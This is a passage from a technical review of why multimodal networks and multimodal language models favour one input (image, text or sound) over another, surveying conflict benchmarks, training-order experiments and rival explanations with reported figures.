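| CRMT | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |

The three balancing methods (OGM, PMR and Gradient-Blending) helped the network resist attacks on the two sound-and-picture datasets, though some helped only slightly. On UCF101, which combines colour video with optical flow, all three made the network easier to attack. Gradient-Blending raised accuracy on unaltered videos from 74.2 to 78.4 per cent but halved accuracy under attack. One possible reason is that the better-trained branches also became more sensitive, although the experiment didn't test this. Adversarial training helped much more than balancing on all three datasets, so a network that has to resist attacks should be trained on them.

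Relying more on one modality can be right even when no input fails. On the AVE videos, sound alone scored 62.16 per cent and the picture alone 31.40. With the asymmetric method of Wei, Luo and Luo, the network ended up relying about three times as much on sound as on the picture, and still did better than with joint training.

Balancing the inputs is therefore most likely to help when the dominant input may fail and the other carries useful information. If the weaker input is the one likely to fail, relying on it more can do harm, as with the missing video in IEMOCAP. If the relation between the inputs may change, the network needs to learn what each contributes on its own, and equal weights don't guarantee that.

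Pretraining may reduce the benefit of balancing modalities. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) describes a module that prepares image networks for missing inputs by balancing their modality preferences. The module worked better in networks trained from scratch than in pretrained ones, so a balancing method for a pretrained network needs testing on that network, with the input failures likely to occur in use.

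## Multimodal language models: does training order explain their preferences?

Developers usually train a language model on text before adding images or sound, but this head start alone doesn't explain why a model might neglect the other inputs. Models trained in the same order differ widely in which input they follow when two disagree, and many recent ones follow the image. Order does seem to affect how well a model learns to use images, but in a comparison of two large models, adding images late lowered the average visual score by less than one point.

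### How these models differ from jointly trained networks

A multimodal language model usually has three parts. An encoder, already trained on images or sound, turns the input into features. A small adapter converts those features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, already trained on text, then produces the answer. Some developers instead train one model on all types of input from the start.

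In the linear theory, both branches start near zero, and how fast each grows determines which is learned first. In multimodal language models, the developer sets the order, and neither the encoder nor the language model starts near zero. The task also changes, from continuing text that has no images to answering questions about images. The theory's formulas for the order of learning and the time ratio therefore don't apply.

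Text in these models carries the question, which the model has to read, and can also carry evidence, such as a caption. A fair test therefore has to put conflicting evidence into different inputs and keep the question neutral.

### Text against images

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, built a test of modality preference called MC². Each of its 2,000 examples pairs a photograph with a short passage that contradicts it. In one, the photograph shows a cake shaped like a fire truck, while the passage describes one shaped like a police car. The model chooses between two answers, then chooses again with the options swapped, and the researchers discard examples where its answer changes. The Vision Ratio is the share of the remaining answers that match the photograph.

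Every model scored above 95 per cent when it received only the photograph or only the passage, so an inability to understand one of them can't explain the models' choices.

| Model family | Vision Ratio of a smaller model, % | Vision Ratio of a larger model, % |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5 | 13.4 (7B) | – |
| Qwen2VL | 16.3 (7B) | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.3 (7B) | 30.1 (72B) |
| InternVL3 | 41.2 (9B) | 81.5 (78B) |
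| Qwen2.5VL | 59.6 (7B) | 78.6 (72B) |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. According to their technical reports, all these models share the three-part design. If early text training alone determined the preference, their ratios should be similar, but they range from 13.4 to 81.5 per cent. In all five families the researchers tested at several sizes, the larger models followed the photograph more. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger language model reduces the image's influence.

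Across ten models, the Vision Ratio correlated strongly with accuracy on seven visual benchmarks (rank correlation 0.964). Qwen2VL-7B, which was not among the ten, fits this pattern less well. It scored higher than LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the benchmarks (72.9 versus 68.4) but followed the photograph less often.

Even when a model can answer from either input, it may be more confident in one. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated this confidence from preference. Their images show a coloured shape, which they made harder to find by shrinking it, covering part of it or adding other shapes. The conflicting text either names a colour or hints at it, for instance by comparing the shape to a morpho butterfly's wings.

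They gave each model the text alone and the image alone, and measured the entropy H of its answer, which is low when the model is confident. The relative uncertainty of the text is

2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

If H is 0.3 for the text and 0.9 for the image, the result is −1, which means the model is much more confident about the text. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this number rose.

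A model's balance point is the number at which it follows each input half the time. The Qwen-VL models had negative balance points, so they followed the text half the time only when they were clearly surer of the text than of the image. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero, so they were neutral or leaned towards text.

This is why a simple ratio can be misleading. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL in this test, mainly because more of the images were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images by its balance point. On MC², Qwen2.5-VL is well ahead even by the simple ratio, so the ranking of two models can depend on the examples.

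The balance point can be misleading if a model is overconfident about text, because its measured uncertainty about the text would be too low and it would seem to prefer images. The balance point also doesn't show where a preference came from. LLaVA and Qwen-VL models both extend a language model trained on text, so this shared history can't explain the difference between them.

### Images, text and sound together

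Models that accept text, images and sound, often called omni-modal, make it harder to defend the explanation that models favour text because they learned it first. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten of these models 1,000 examples in which the three inputs pointed to three different answers. Eight models followed the image more than half the time, with Gemini 3 Flash doing so 82 per cent of the time. The other two, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, followed the text 52 per cent of the time. No model followed the sound more than 21 per cent of the time.

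When given only two conflicting inputs, all ten models favoured the image over text, and text over sound. So the two models that had favoured text in the three-way test switched to the image when the sound was removed. A fixed ranking of modalities, whether it came from training order or something else, wouldn't produce that switch.

The difference from MC² may come partly from the text. An MC² passage describes a scene in about 39 words on average, while the three-way test uses one short statement, such as "the bird is squawking". The three-way test also asks a different question, which is what the example is "mainly about".

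*Tri-PvP* controls for the kind of evidence each input carries. A photograph of a dog and a picture of the sentence "A dog is involved here" are both images, but only the photograph shows a dog. For audio, the benchmark uses either a recording of the sound or a spoken statement. It has 8,000 examples covering animals, emotions, environments and music, with open questions that don't mention seeing or hearing. A second language model sorts the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 97.1 per cent of a sample.

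The researchers tested five models in four conditions each. The image was the most common source of the answer in 18 of the 20 cases, and sound was the least common source in 18. The table gives the results for two of the models, averaged over all six possible orders of the three inputs in the prompt. "Neutral" answers point out the conflict or report all three inputs without choosing one.

| Image and sound | Qwen2.5-Omni: image / text / sound, % | Neutral, % | Gemma 4: image / text / sound, % | Neutral, % |
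|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, recording | 56.2 / 24.8 / 3.2 | 8.6 | 63.1 / 22.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Photograph, spoken statement | 50.0 / 8.3 / 7.8 | 26.6 | 57.3 / 16.0 / 14.5 | 1.2 |
| Written statement, recording | 33.0 / 21.5 / 4.3 | 34.5 | 53.4 / 33.5 / 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Written statement, spoken statement | 24.0 / 9.4 / 8.2 | 55.7 | 46.5 / 24.7 / 12.0 | 7.6 |

Replacing the photograph with a written statement cut Qwen2.5-Omni's reliance on the image from 56.2 to 33.0 per cent. The model's training history was the same in both conditions, so training order can't explain this change. The researchers suggest that the encoders might explain it. Image encoders usually learn from photographs, whereas many audio encoders start from speech recognition, so each produces better features for the kind of evidence the models rely on more. They didn't test this by swapping encoders.

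Even the image's position in the prompt can matter a great deal. When given both statements, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9 per cent of cases if the image came first and in 17.4 per cent if it came in the middle. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single conflict score unless they also know the test format.

### Video against sound

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the soundtracks of half of a set of 500 videos. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to describe the images and sound in each video, and used another language model to score the descriptions. The descriptions of sound scored 60 per cent for the original videos and 23 per cent for those with replaced soundtracks.

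The model's internal features contained information about the sound. When the researchers translated the audio features into words, those words covered 61.4 per cent of the sounds. Finished descriptions scored 23, but on a different measure, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much of the audio information the model failed to use. In a more direct experiment, the researchers blocked the deeper layers from passing video information to the words being generated, and descriptions of the mismatched sound improved.

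Blocking the audio on the original videos made no such difference. The model could still describe the sound, apparently by inferring it from the picture. The 60 per cent score therefore overstates how much the model used the audio.

The model's choice of words also closely matched that of the vision-language model it was built from. This match is consistent with the model having learned vision before sound and continued to rely on it more. But it is equally consistent with too little training on sound, the explanation Selvakumar and colleagues favour.

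Different kinds of model can rely on opposite modalities for the same dataset. On the emotion clips of CREMA-D, the small networks in earlier sections relied more on sound. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n on all 7,442 clips without further training. The models' mistakes with both face and voice were much like those with the face alone and unlike those with the voice alone. Relying on the face may be partly justified, since Gemma 3n mostly erred by answering "neutral" when given only the voice.

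However, emotion models don't all favour the face. *Layer Roles Matter* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that AffectGPT, a language model specialised for emotions, concentrated its attention on the audio. Attention is weaker evidence than a conflict test, because a model can attend to an input without its answer depending on it.

### Experiments that change the order

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training order, because developers change many things at once. The most useful experiments are in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), for which researchers at Meta trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens were text alone, and the rest were half text and half images with text. The longer the models trained on text alone, the worse they did on most visual tasks.

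That experiment varied the amount of visual data along with the training order. The model that began with both inputs received about 500 billion tokens of visual data, while the one with the longest text phase received 100 billion.

A second experiment fixed this by training every checkpoint on the same additional 200 billion tokens. The layers reserved for images started from random weights each time. After a longer text phase, those layers were less active, and the model directed less attention to the image. The researchers call this "vision laziness". This result is the best evidence that earlier text training changes how a model learns from images, but the checkpoints with longer text phases had also seen more text in total. The effect could come from knowing more language, regardless of when the model learned it.

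The third experiment compared two models with 13.5 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. One received images from the start and the other only after 60 per cent of training.

| Average score | Images from the start | Images after 60% of training |
|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding, all groups | 41.42 | 40.66 |
| General questions about images | 51.50 | 49.89 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 38.90 | 37.03 |
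| Reading text and charts | 25.15 | 26.22 |
| Spatial and other visual skills | 50.14 | 49.50 |
| Text-only tasks | 52.86 | 51.78 |

The overall difference in visual understanding is less than one point, and the researchers report only one run of each model. Performance on reading text and charts improved with the later start. Text-only accuracy fell by about as much as visual understanding, so the late start did not harm vision in particular.

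The researchers say that both models received the same amount of visual data. But half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion, which doesn't fit into the last 40 per cent of training unless the later steps were larger, so the amounts may be only approximately equal. The learning rate may also have been lower by the time training on images began. In Pawlak's single-input networks, a low learning rate caused much of what looked like permanent damage from a bad start.

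*Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) reports a similar small effect. For a 1-billion-parameter model, adding images 80 per cent of the way through text training gave results 2 per cent better, averaged over six tasks, than adding them after text training had finished. So a model can get at least some of the benefit of early images without training on them from the start.

The Meta researchers also trained on text, image understanding and image generation in three separate stages, in all six possible orders. Joint training did better than every order, including those that began with vision, on almost every measure. Part of the reason is forgetting, since replaying some earlier data helped a little. In the linear theory, the first modality stays learned while the second catches up, but a model can forget what it learned first when training moves on to entirely different data.

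Models can train on text and multimodal data together without getting worse at text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models with 71 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 250 billion tokens of text plus up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same regardless of the amount of multimodal data.

The experiment on vision laziness measured activity and attention inside the models, and the others measured skill. None tested which input the models follow when two inputs conflict, so they don't show that a different training order would have changed the preferences found by MC² or Tri-PvP.

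### Other explanations

The strongest rival explanation is the data used late in training, because researchers have used such data to change models' preferences without changing their earlier training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that went against their existing preference. The shift in preference grew with the share of examples containing conflicting text and images, and it was larger in Qwen2.5VL-7B than in the 3B version.

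*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports a comparable result for images against sound. Before extra training, 42.8 per cent of answers followed the audio. Training on a complete two-by-two grid of examples raised this to 61.3 per cent, and training on only the "single-direction" part of the grid raised it to 45.1 per cent. The partial training also produced many unreadable answers. Excluding unreadable answers, the figures are 43.0 per cent before the extra training, 67.0 per cent with the full grid and 55.1 per cent with the partial grid, so the partial data also helped, but less than the full grid.

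Instructions can change which modality a model follows without any further training. Telling Qwen2VL-7B to rely on the image raised the share of its MC² answers that followed the image from 15.3 to 32.3 per cent. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal features raised the share to 48.1 per cent. The model must already have had access to much of the visual information, unlike a branch that has yet to learn anything.

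Poor encoders are a less convincing explanation, at least for speech and text. The four models in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) answered 77 to 97 per cent of questions correctly from audio alone but still favoured conflicting text. Training the audio adapter on conflicts increased reliance on text by 26.5 per cent, while adjusting the language model reduced it by 23.9 per cent. The problem therefore seems to be how the language model weighs the inputs. Tri-PvP's results are consistent with encoders mattering more for other sounds, such as music or barking.

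The amount of data has no simple effect either. In the Meta study, raising the share of text in the training data from 10 to 70 per cent, with the rest split evenly between understanding and generating images, improved average visual understanding from 32.7 to 38.1. At 90 per cent text, it fell to 35.8. Training on fewer images can therefore improve a model's use of them, as long as it still gets enough.

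An input's number of tokens doesn't determine its influence. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the written request had the fewest tokens but received at least 60 per cent of the attention in every layer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the request tells the model what to do, but it shows that having more tokens isn't enough to get an input more attention.

Some questions about images can be answered, or at least narrowed down, from the text alone. In *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, with plain white ones. With four options per question, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 57.80 to 40.17 per cent, still 15 points above guessing. Training on such questions would reward a model for relying on text, as the early visual question answering data did. Zheng and colleagues also blame stronger language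 models, training objectives and differences in learning speed, but removing inputs from a trained model can't distinguish between these causes.

Finally, a model may favour a particular answer rather than an input. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked VideoLLaMA 2 whether sound and video matched. Three ways of aligning the two inputs in training changed how readily it answered "yes" or "no", but its accuracy stayed near chance. In a conflict test with yes-or-no answers, a bias towards one answer could look like a modality preference unless each input supports "yes" equally often.

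### How far the linear theory carries over

The closest parallel is the error that the first modality leaves for the second to reduce. If a language model already predicts most words of a caption, the image can improve its predictions only a little, much as branch A leaves a smaller residual rate for B when the two are correlated. Sound in ordinary videos is similar, because the picture often reveals what is making the noise. This explanation fits two measured results, the less active image layers in the Meta experiment and the guessed sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni. It is still an analogy, since neither study measured the error left for the second input or looked for a saddle point.

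The linear theory also predicts that a late modality catches up if it adds any useful information. The Meta checkpoints all stopped after the same 200 billion tokens, so we can't tell from them whether the image layers were permanently weaker or only slower to learn. Training them further would help answer this.

Researchers could test the effect of order directly by training models on identical data in different orders, with the same learning rate when each input is introduced. They would then give the models the same instruction tuning and compare their balance points on conflicting inputs, over several random starts. If the balance points differed even though the models were equally accurate on each input alone, training order would be the likely cause.
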